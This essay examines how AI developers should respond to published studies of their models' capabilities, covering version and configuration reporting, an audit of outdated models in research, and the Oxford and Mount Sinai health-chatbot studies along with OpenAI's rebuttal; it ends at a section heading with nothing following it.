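# Should AI Labs Correct Published Research About Their Models? The Norms for Claims About Frontier AI

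## Capability claims, and the difference between correcting and policing them

A *capability claim* is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do something, or does it at a given rate. "The model fails at diagnosis" is a capability claim, and so is a company's announcement that its model solves 90% of a set of physics problems. Hospitals, investors and legislators act on such statements. The European Union's AI Act already uses test scores to classify the risk of AI models, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Validating Claims About AI* (2025).

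Anyone can make a claim about a model, but the *developer* (or *lab*), the company that trains the model and offers it to users, usually knows the most about whether the claim is true. A *frontier developer* trains the most capable models. A developer can respond to a false published claim about its model by keeping quiet, arguing back, or using its power over the people who made the claim. The norms for choosing among these responses are unsettled.

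### What a checkable claim contains

"The model fails at diagnosis" omits nearly everything a reader would need to test it.

In a capability claim, "the model" can be ambiguous. Names such as GPT-4 cover whole families, and companies keep changing the members, as *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) explains. A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version that someone can test again later, whereas a company can point a product name or alias at a different model overnight. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) calls for journals to require the exact version string, much as clinical studies must report drug lot numbers. The claim should also include the test date, since a company may alter a model without changing its name.

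The *configuration* is everything besides the model that affects a result: the version, the reasoning setting (how much the model works through a problem before answering), the tools, the prompt and the number of attempts. Much of it is handled by the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tasks during a test, keeps its memory and runs its tools. The provider and the safeguards are easy to overlook. Two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are public bodies from nine countries and the EU. According to the guide, evaluators should also record whether a model's safeguards were on. Without that record, readers can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

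The number of attempts alone can change how capable a model appears. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right diagnosis on each try, and the tries are independent. A tester who counts one attempt will report about 30%. A tester who gives credit when any of five attempts is right will report 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both testers are reporting honestly, but readers can't make much of either figure without knowing the scoring rule.

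*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, by rewording instructions, raising the reasoning setting, or supplying tools. Too little elicitation hides abilities the model has. Elicitation can also inflate a model's score if the tester tunes the prompt on the same questions used to produce that score. The International Network's guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and tells evaluators to use separate questions for tuning and for the reported score.

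That leaves the tasks, the scoring and the comparison. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Picking a disease from four options is a different task from questioning a patient, though a headline writer might call both "diagnosis". If another AI model marks the answers, someone has to check its marks against human judgement. A score of 45% could be poor or impressive, depending on how well doctors do on the same cases.

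With the gaps filled, the claim might read like this (the figures are invented):

> In March 2026, the July 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o mini gave the correct diagnosis for 54 of 120 written case descriptions on its first attempt. It was given one short prompt and had no reasoning, tools or web search. Two physicians marked the answers. Five junior doctors averaged 81 correct diagnoses on the same cases.

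A reader can check that and can also see how little it implies about a newer model with a search tool, or about use in a hospital ward.

Claims tend to lose details as people repeat them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) describe a hypothetical study of this sort whose abstract concludes that large language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a clinician reasonably believes it. This is now a *class-level claim*, a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general drawn from tests of particular models. Such a claim can go well beyond what was tested, since the median study in their survey tested models weaker than the best then available. They caution, though, that a missing setting makes a claim hard to interpret, and that a stronger model with better tools might still fail the test.

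Favorable claims about models are stretched in the same way. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues compare what is claimed from a score with what the test covered. They judge that a high GPQA score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions. It is weaker evidence for scientific knowledge in general, and largely fails to support a claim of graduate-level reasoning. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make the stronger argument that every benchmark score is an inference about capability and presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means.

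A claim can understate or overstate what a model can do. Understating it can leave regulators unprepared for a dangerous system or patients without a useful one, while overstating it can lead people to give the model work it will do badly.

### Who makes the claims, and who checks them

Academics publish most often as preprints, in journals or at conferences. A preprint is a paper posted before peer review. On arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, volunteers quickly check that a submission fits its subject area and would interest researchers, as the server's page *Volunteer Moderators* describes, but they don't referee it. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now requires review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, but it still accepts ordinary research papers, including tests of models, without peer review. Journals and conferences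 send papers to referees, who normally judge the manuscript without repeating the tests. Referees also have few rules to apply to studies of closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies only one policy on such studies at any research venue.

Developers make claims in company posts and in *system cards*, the reports they publish with a model on its tests, limits and risks. An outside organisation may contribute a test to a system card, but the developer decides what goes in. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote that companies normally "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Chan listed ways for a company to make its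 model look better without reporting a false number, such as choosing the benchmarks it wins or comparing its model with a rival's older version. He didn't assume deceit, since even developers find it hard to know how well models perform.

A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models, often under an agreement with it. Such agreements can conflict with the evaluator's independence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes third-party work from tests by developers and their contractors, and values it partly because it is free of commercial and contractual ties, but adds that outsiders need access and permission from the developer. Evaluators can also have political or ideological conflicts of interest, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers these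 harder to detect than financial ones. Some of what evaluators know should also stay private. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI Safety Institute favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or could leak test questions to future models.

Rivals also publish claims. *IBIB* (2026) was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells business AI systems, and it ranks eleven outside systems, several of them sold by competitors. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and also that no vendor had notice or a chance to reply before publication.

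Journalists mostly repeat other people's claims, and their editors can rarely check more than the paper or post behind the story. On social media, nobody checks claims before they are posted. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) uses such posts as a source of examples and possible failures, but not as evidence of how often a failure occurs, because nobody knows how many successful attempts went unposted.

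Second opinions after publication would make up for some of this, but they are rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their numbers differed by more than 5% about half the time. So a single published figure deserves some suspicion, whoever reports it.

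### What the developer holds

A developer is a reader of the research about its models, with interests and powers that other readers lack.

It holds the model, and so decides who may test it and how deeply. Most outsiders can send questions and read answers; the developer can inspect the internal workings and switch off the safeguards. It also holds the old versions. Wolfrath and colleagues went through biomedical papers that used a named model and found that in 42% of the mentions the company had already retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. Once that happens an outsider who doubts the result cannot repeat the test. The developer can, if it has kept the model. (Models with open weights, which anyone can download and keep, escape this problem.)

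A developer may know from its own unpublished tests that a critical study is wrong or right. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that independent verifiers be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

Even independent tests rely on the developer's numbers. The International Network's guide advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's reported scores and investigate large differences, because a provider may be serving a faulty copy of the model. This is a sensible way to catch bugs, but if the developer's score is inflated, evaluators will look for mistakes in the wrong place.

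The developer also has a financial interest in how capable its models are judged to be. It usually gains when their capabilities are overstated, because capable models sell. For dangerous capabilities, it can gain from understatement, since a low score on a test of help with weapons may spare the company restrictions and delays. In both cases, the party with the best evidence has the strongest reason to use it selectively, which is why letting the company correct the record and keeping it out of the dispute both sound right.

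### From silence to the courts

*Correcting* a claim means answering it with evidence or argument while leaving its authors free to publish. *Policing* means using power over access, contracts, jobs, journals or courts to control what people publish or what stays published. A developer's options range from correcting to policing.

| Response | What the developer does | Who decides what happens to the claim |
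|---|---|---|
| Silence | Publishes nothing | Nobody; the claim stands |
| Public comment | Points to an old snapshot, a missing setting or a scoring error | Readers |
| Re-run with released data | Repeats the test and publishes prompts, answers and scores | Readers, who can check the work |
| Letter to the journal | Submits a critique or asks for a correction | The editor |
| Retraction demand | Asks the journal to withdraw the paper's findings | The editor |
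| Loss of access | Closes accounts or ends early access | The developer |
| Contractual veto | Uses an agreement to block, delay or edit a publication | The developer |
| Legal action | Sues, or threatens to | A court, or an author who cannot afford one |

The right-hand column shows where correcting becomes policing. When readers or an editor decide, the developer has to persuade them, but in the lower rows it can get its way even if it is wrong.

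Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a way to distinguish correcting from policing. They call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power and access. They also ask whether evaluators can keep testing new releases and run hostile tests without risking their access. By that standard, a lab's response can amount to policing even if the paper stays online, because the author may lose the access needed for the next one.

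The cases in the middle of the table are harder to classify. A public comment would be harmless between equals, but a researcher may depend on the commenting company for credits or early access. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that such dependence pushes people away from unwelcome findings, even without explicit censorship. A company can reduce the pressure by saying publicly that access does not depend on results.

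The most useful reply a developer can give is a re-run that addresses the claim at issue. If a study found that an old snapshot failed, a new model's success rebuts only the broader reading that "AI" in general fails, and the finding about the snapshot stands. To show that the study itself was wrong, the developer has to run the same snapshot on the same tasks and show what the original configuration concealed. If the public can no longer access that snapshot, it is even more important to publish the full answers, because readers would otherwise have to take the company's word.

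Whether developers should send letters to journals or demand retractions is a separate dispute. Many journals follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* includes a workflow based on that guidance. It reserves corrections for small errors that leave the conclusions standing, and retractions for cases such as clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. When editors lack the information to choose, they can publish an expression of concern. In its revised guidelines, COPE expects outsiders to raise problems and lets retraction notices credit them by name, with their permission, as Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports. On this view, a developer that writes to the editor is doing what any careful reader may do, and the journal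 still makes the decision.

The objection is that labs, unlike most careful readers, have legal departments, so their requests for correction can carry a threat of litigation. JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, written for journal editors, warns that fear of litigation can make editors reluctant to retract when authors threaten to sue. The same fear could push an editor towards retraction when the threat comes from a company. A lab can also ask for too much. If a paper reports an accurate result about a retired model but its title extends that result to all of AI, the title should be narrowed. Retracting the paper would also remove a sound finding.

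Developers sometimes have a defensible reason to restrict researchers. A developer may close an account that someone is using to extract dangerous instructions, and an evaluation contract may let it remove trade secrets or weapons details from a report. But such restrictions can be hard to tell apart from retaliation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that developers often claimed to support independent research without stating which tests their usage policies allowed, and that some AI companies had begun to use their terms of service to deter analysis. A researcher who loses access under vague terms cannot know which rule applied, and a colleague who hears about it may drop a similar study. Contracts are easier to judge. A clause that lets the company remove dangerous instructions protects the public, but one that lets it remove a conclusion, or delay it until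 after a product launch, gives the company control of the finding.

Silence belongs in the table because it is also a choice. A developer that knows a claim is false and says nothing leaves readers misinformed, whether the error hurts or helps its sales. Whether it owes the public a correction is a moral question, and the answer has to apply to errors that flatter the developer too.

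## Why published studies often misdescribe current models

Researchers can report a test accurately and still mislead readers about current AI models. For example, they might test a model in 2024, publish the paper in a journal in 2026, and use the present tense to describe "AI" in the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose hypothetical diagnosis study appeared above, set out to measure how often something like this happens.

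### What the "Frontier Lag" audit measured

Two researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models in general or well-known ones by name. The search returned 112,303 papers, and they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. They chose to compare medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A DeepSeek language model sorted the papers and extracted the details, mostly from titles and abstracts, and the researchers coded a sample by hand to check the model's work.

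They compared models of different ages using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI builds this index from models' scores on many benchmarks, using a statistical method that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

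For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from the score of the best model publicly available on the test date. This method favors the papers, because a study of five models counts as current even if only one of them was current.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six had tested the best model of its day. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Researchers did move to better models, but the scores of the models they tested rose only about two-thirds as fast as the best available score, which was rising by about 12.5 points a year.

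Readers are further behind than these figures suggest, because they read a paper some time after the testing was done. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the papers published each month with that month's best model and found that the average gap grew from 7.64 points in April 2023 to 22.46 points three years later.

### Older models, cheaper siblings, missing settings

Much of the gap comes from the age of the models tested. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was still the most common main model in papers published in the third quarter of 2025, after which GPT-4o replaced it. The audit found that in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. That count is partly a guess, because only 174 of the 810 named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others said only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When they inferred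 the version from the paper's date instead, the overall median gap fell to 9.01 points, so the gap isn't mainly due to their assumption.

Even a researcher who tests a new model may not be testing the strongest one available, because companies sell cheaper models alongside their best, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers where a stronger sibling was already available at the time of the test and had come out within 90 days of the tested model. They found 4,014 such papers, with a median shortfall of 12.63 points on the ECI. In 2,588 of them, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the audit are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes those papers and cuts the median to 8.54. On a different capability index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the median is zero. The ECI shortfall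 was also bound to be positive, because the comparison included only papers where a stronger sibling existed. The audit shows that many researchers test the cheaper sibling, but it doesn't reliably measure how much difference that makes.

Authors also often leave out the model's configuration. Of 1,044 abstracts on models with a reasoning setting, 23 (2.2%) mentioned whether reasoning was on. Full texts are a fairer test because abstracts are short, but only 21.2% of them mentioned it. For models that could use tools, 5.6% of full texts disclosed whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers gave every setting that applied.

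Studies omit the test date just as often. Gringras and Salahshoor found a date in 18.4% of the full texts they could read, including 28% of those in medicine and 5% of those in coding. Stricter journals may do better. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier review of 159 papers from leading medical journals, about half of which gave the date.

This would matter less if authors limited their conclusions to the models they tested. But an estimated 52.5% of abstracts made claims about a whole class of models, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% with each year of publication. The estimate depends on human judgement because it uses a hand-coded sample to correct the language model's mistakes. It would be 50.2% with one author's codes and 58.6% with the other's. The audit also counts all class-level claims equally, although a conclusion about "language models" is easier to defend when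 it is based on a dozen leading systems than when it is based on GPT-4o mini.

### How small losses compound

Suppose nine features of a test each hold a model back slightly, so that each lets it keep 95% of the performance it would otherwise have shown. If the nine effects are independent, they multiply:

0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

If each of nine features of a test setup preserves 95% of what the model can do, the tester sees 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63, or 63%. If each preserves 90%, the tester sees 0.90⁹ ≈ 0.39, or 39%. No single choice looks careless in either case. In practice the effects are not independent. A better prompt may make up for a missing tool, which would make the total loss smaller than the multiplication implies.

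Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. They start from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Nine successive downgrades reduce the score to 9.9%.

Nobody ran a test that scored 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are estimates that Gringras and Salahshoor interpolated from the closest public comparisons. The other three use measured scores, but each of those also changes the model, as does one of the estimated steps:

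| What the step is meant to represent | Share of the score kept | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Cheaper tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Simpler harness | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| No tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

These four steps alone bring 80.8% down to about 23%. Some of that drop must come from using weaker models, but the figures don't show how much comes from that and how much from a simpler harness or missing tools. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose all of this and call the example an illustration. It should not be cited as evidence that poor testing hides seven-eighths of a model's ability.

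Their count of real papers with several problems at once is more useful. They counted papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind, used or reported its configuration inadequately, and made a class-level claim without comparing the model with people. In the four fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three faults. The share rises to 36.8% if either a class-level claim or a missing human comparison is enough to count as the third fault.

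### How well the finding holds up

The weakest part of the audit is its dates. Measuring the gap at the time of testing requires knowing when that was, but only 746 papers both stated a test date and tested a model that could be placed on the index over the period studied. Their median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. For nearly all the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because an earlier test date means comparing the tested model with weaker ones. The median gap is 3.83 points if they assume a delay of 365 days, and 14.84 points if they assume none.

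The 3.52 figure may not be right for the whole literature either, because researchers who record their test dates may also choose models more carefully. The evidence supports only a rough range of 3 to 15 points for the gap. It more strongly supports growth in the gap, which was at least 1.83 points a year under every delay tested.

The gap was very likely to be above zero because almost no paper can test a model better than the best one available. Gringras and Salahshoor concede that their statistical test of this was close to a tautology.

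The coding also had problems. The two authors agreed on which model was a paper's main one in only 72.3% of the cases they compared, below the standard they had preregistered. Their protocol required them to stop and revise the procedure, but they didn't. They later made it a rule to always choose the highest-scoring model. They calculated that other choices from the extracted lists would have put the median gap between 10.45 and 14.01 points, though that range still relies on the assumed dates.

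A larger limit is that nobody re-ran the studies. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a paper's distance from the frontier doesn't measure its distance from the truth, and they don't claim that any particular paper is wrong. The ECI is a general index, so a model can gain ten points through better mathematics and coding without getting better at reading an electrocardiogram. To learn whether a published failure still occurs, someone has to give the same task to a newer model.

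The audit also tested one version of the complaint that academics are biased against AI, which is that critics pick weak models to get bad results. If they did, negative papers should have larger gaps than positive ones, but Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference. They estimated that the gap for negative papers was 0.29 points smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Even the upper end is tiny compared with a gap of several points. This is evidence against bias in the choice of model, though the labels were imperfect and the audit didn't measure other possible sources of bias, such as careless prompting or harsh marking.

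Even without any such bias, the literature probably understates what AI can do, because studies with favourable results used old models too. Favourable claims about "AI" in general can instead lead readers to overestimate a particular model. A school that reads that "AI" can do a task may buy a cheaper model than the one the researchers tested.

### Publication delay and the choice of model

Gringras and Salahshoor could not separate slow publication, the obvious explanation for the lag, from other causes, such as the cost of the best models. Two other sets of data help, and both measure a model's age rather than its ability.

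Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research. For each record that named a model in its title or abstract, they measured the time from the release of the newest model family named to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because a family that gets no new releases grows three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of families, the average would have risen to almost 33 months. Their moves to newer families offset a little over half of that rise.

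Randomised trials, the studies that doctors trust most, had the longest lag. The median trial tested a model family 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the time research takes, although trials do take longer. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs. But 62% of trials had tested a family its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints.

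This argument is weaker than it looks, because removing the discontinued group from the comparison also removes much of the delay it was supposed to test for. A team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was current, and published in 2025 would be in that group because the trial was slow. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of current model families. The practical suggestion is sound either way. Researchers could design trials so that they can replace the model partway through, or commit in advance to using the newest one available when the trial begins.

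Trials also did badly on reporting. Half of those that named a model family gave enough detail to identify the version, the lowest share of any type of study that tested models. Across all designs, the share rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026, so reporting in medicine is at least improving. (This is a looser standard than the audit's, since a version number or an access date was enough.)

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 papers and reports by hand. When each work appeared, the newest model in it was a median of 281 days old, with medians of 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Thirty-five of the 40 tested at least one model family that already had a public successor, and only three clearly re-ran any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the sample to cover a wide range of work and coded it alone, with help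 from an AI model, so these numbers can't represent the whole field. Even quickly published work can rely on old models. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, and the newest model in the paper was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 relied on models between 455 and 722 days old.

Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from the currency of a claim, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim after the models have changed. A ranking of chatbots may be out of date after one release. A finding about how students come to trust a chatbot can last much longer, though a new model could change that too. A result that names the model and the date, like the earlier diagnosis example, stays true whatever companies release next, so authors could fix many of these problems by adding those details, without repeating any experiments.

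### The Oxford health-advice study

The best-known recent dispute about outdated models concerns a University of Oxford study of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,298 UK participants read descriptions of medical problems, then had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted health website.

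When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026, almost sixteen months after the last participant had finished. That month, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* used it as the leading example of research that is already out of date when published. The article credited the point to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology columnist, who had noted that the study covered only those three models. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2. Axios' second example was a study led by a Brown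 University researcher on whether AI therapy breaches ethical standards. That study had used GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

The criticism is fair to anyone who took the Oxford result as a measurement of 2026 chatbots, but less fair to the paper, which names the three models in its abstract and gives the test dates in its methods section. Bean and colleagues described their results as a lower bound, and said that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks but might not help real users more.

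The main problem they found is also one that better medical knowledge would not obviously fix. The models already knew enough to name a relevant condition 19 times out of 20, so a more knowledgeable model had little room to improve on that question. The trouble arose in conversations with users. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message omitted important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

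But the finding is also partly about the models. A good doctor asks about symptoms a patient forgets to mention, and a newer model might do the same. The models also plainly caused some of the failures. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A later model might be more consistent. It would also have plenty of room to improve its advice on what to do next, which the models alone got wrong over 40% of the time. The study can't show whether today's chatbots have closed the gap between what they can answer alone and what users learn from them.

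The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, uses the same study to explain which results survive a change of models. He sees little value in knowing that people did slightly better with GPT-4o than with Command R+, since that doesn't show how the successors of either would perform. He is more interested in a weakness common to all three models, because it may come from the technology and not from one company's product. Reiter accepts that a newer model might do better on the Oxford task, but says that anyone who claims so needs solid experimental data. The age of the tested model is a good reason to doubt that a result still holds, but it is not evidence that the result has changed. A higher score on a medical exam wouldn't be enough in this case, because Bean and colleagues found that exam-style questions largely failed to predict how people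 fared with the models. They also found that simulated patients, played by another AI model, were not a good substitute for real ones.

Old models also stay in use after better ones arrive. Bean and colleagues included Llama 3 because anyone can download it, which made it a likely base for specialised medical software. A clinic that runs such software needs evidence about Llama 3, even if newer models are much better. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to compare the models in published papers with the best *affordable* model of the time, as well as the best model overall, but they lacked the historical prices to do so. Their gap therefore measures how far researchers are from the best AI on the market, but not how far they are from the AI that most people use.

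## How developers have answered unfavourable studies

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested it from 9 to 11 January, and *Nature Medicine* published their paper on 23 February. Testing began so soon after the launch that OpenAI could hardly call the study out of date. It objected to the form of the test instead. In June a different *Nature Medicine* paper was unfavourable to the medical AI company OpenEvidence, which asked the journal to retract the paper.

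### What the Mount Sinai team tested

*Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined whether the product would send people with emergencies to hospital. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, which ranged from a sore throat to an asthma attack. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and heart rate. They ran each of these 60 cases 16 times, for a total of 960 responses. The runs varied the patient's race and gender, whether the prompt included a remark that might sway the judgement (such as someone playing down the symptoms), and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as having no insurance.

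Every prompt ended with the same four options: monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24–48 hours (C), or go to the emergency room now (D). The chatbot had to pick one letter, explain its choice in at most 150 words and state its confidence. Its instructions were to use only the information in the message and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

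Three physicians had used medical guidelines to work out the right letter for each vignette. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). They accepted only one letter for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half.

The researchers counted a response as *under-triage* when it recommended less urgent care than the physicians had. The figure that made the news was 51.6%, the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged. It represents 33 of 64 responses, and those 64 came from two scenarios:

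| Scenario | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |

The "52% of emergencies" figure is the average of two scenarios, one that the chatbot got wrong 88% of the time and one that it got wrong 16% of the time. A third scenario could have moved the average a long way in either direction. The 16 runs of each vignette do little to reduce this uncertainty, because they describe the same illness.

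During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including them lowers its under-triage rate for emergencies from 52% to 17% (33 of 192 responses). Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to write, so neither estimates how often the product would fail in real emergencies. The researchers also ran the two sets of tests more than two weeks apart, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

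The chatbot in the study also made the opposite error, recommending a doctor 65% of the time when the physicians thought a patient could safely stay at home.

Another finding concerned the banner with a crisis line's number that ChatGPT Health is supposed to show when a user is at risk of suicide. In one scenario, a patient with suicidal thoughts had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the prompt also included normal measurements or test results. Across seven such scenarios, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

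The researchers' institution made claims that these counts don't support. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". But the banner appeared in 17% of responses where the patient had identified a method and in 20% of the others, which is close to no difference. "Inconsistent" would have been accurate and still a serious criticism. The press release also said that 40 million people used ChatGPT Health each day. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's figure for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole, and that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health.

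### What the referees had already said

The referees raised OpenAI's main objections before OpenAI did, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published with the paper. One referee didn't think the prompts resembled anything a patient would write, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four levels. The same referee was troubled that a major claim rested on four emergency vignettes. After seeing the textbook cases, the referee wrote that the product seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested.

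Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the requirement that the chatbot answer with a letter because it made the scoring reproducible. They confirmed that they had tested no other wording, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that their tidy vignettes gave the chatbot the best possible conditions, so real users, who leave things out, would probably get no better results.

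Another referee objected to the title of the revised manuscript, which still included "Under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence" although the team had tested one product. The objection kept a claim about consumer AI in general out of print without any help from the developer, and the published title names ChatGPT Health and calls the study a structured test.

### OpenAI's reply and its re-run

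An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed research on AI in health care but said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health or how it is designed to work. Medical Economics reported the spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and was still working on its safety before releasing it more widely. Pulse, a publication for British doctors, carried a similar statement, in which OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model.

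A member of OpenAI's health team then replied more specifically on X, in a post that Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes at length. The team member wrote that the failures came from only two scenarios, with roughly 85% from one of them. OpenAI had re-run the evaluation on the researchers' released data, they said, this time letting the model answer naturally and ask questions, and it asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases.

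The first point is correct, and 28 of 33 is 85%. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already reported the same count in their results, after the referees pressed them for a breakdown. OpenAI was therefore correcting the headlines more than the study. That is still useful, because far more people read "missed half of medical emergencies" than read the results section.

The re-run is less convincing because it measured something different. The Mount Sinai team tested whether ChatGPT Health recommended the right level of care, while OpenAI reported whether its model asked for more information. A good doctor might ask too, but a patient whose breathing is getting worse also needs the right advice at the end, and the post as Kucharski quotes it gives no figure for how often the model went on to give it. If "apparently concerning cases" means the 33 failures, the model may have asked nothing in as many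 as six of them.

The quoted post doesn't identify the version of the model either. OpenAI had been updating it, so an improvement could have come from a newer model or from the freer format. To separate the two, OpenAI would have had to run the January version in both formats and publish the full conversations.

OpenAI argued more generally that ChatGPT Health works through conversation, so a test without conversation can't measure its performance. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that conversation helps. The Oxford participants described earlier could talk to their chatbots for as long as they liked, and they did much worse than the same models did alone. Those models were older, and ChatGPT Health may be better at drawing out what a patient forgets to mention. A re-run in which the company supplies the patient's answers, or stops after the model's first question, can't show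 whether it is.

### An independent test of the format objection

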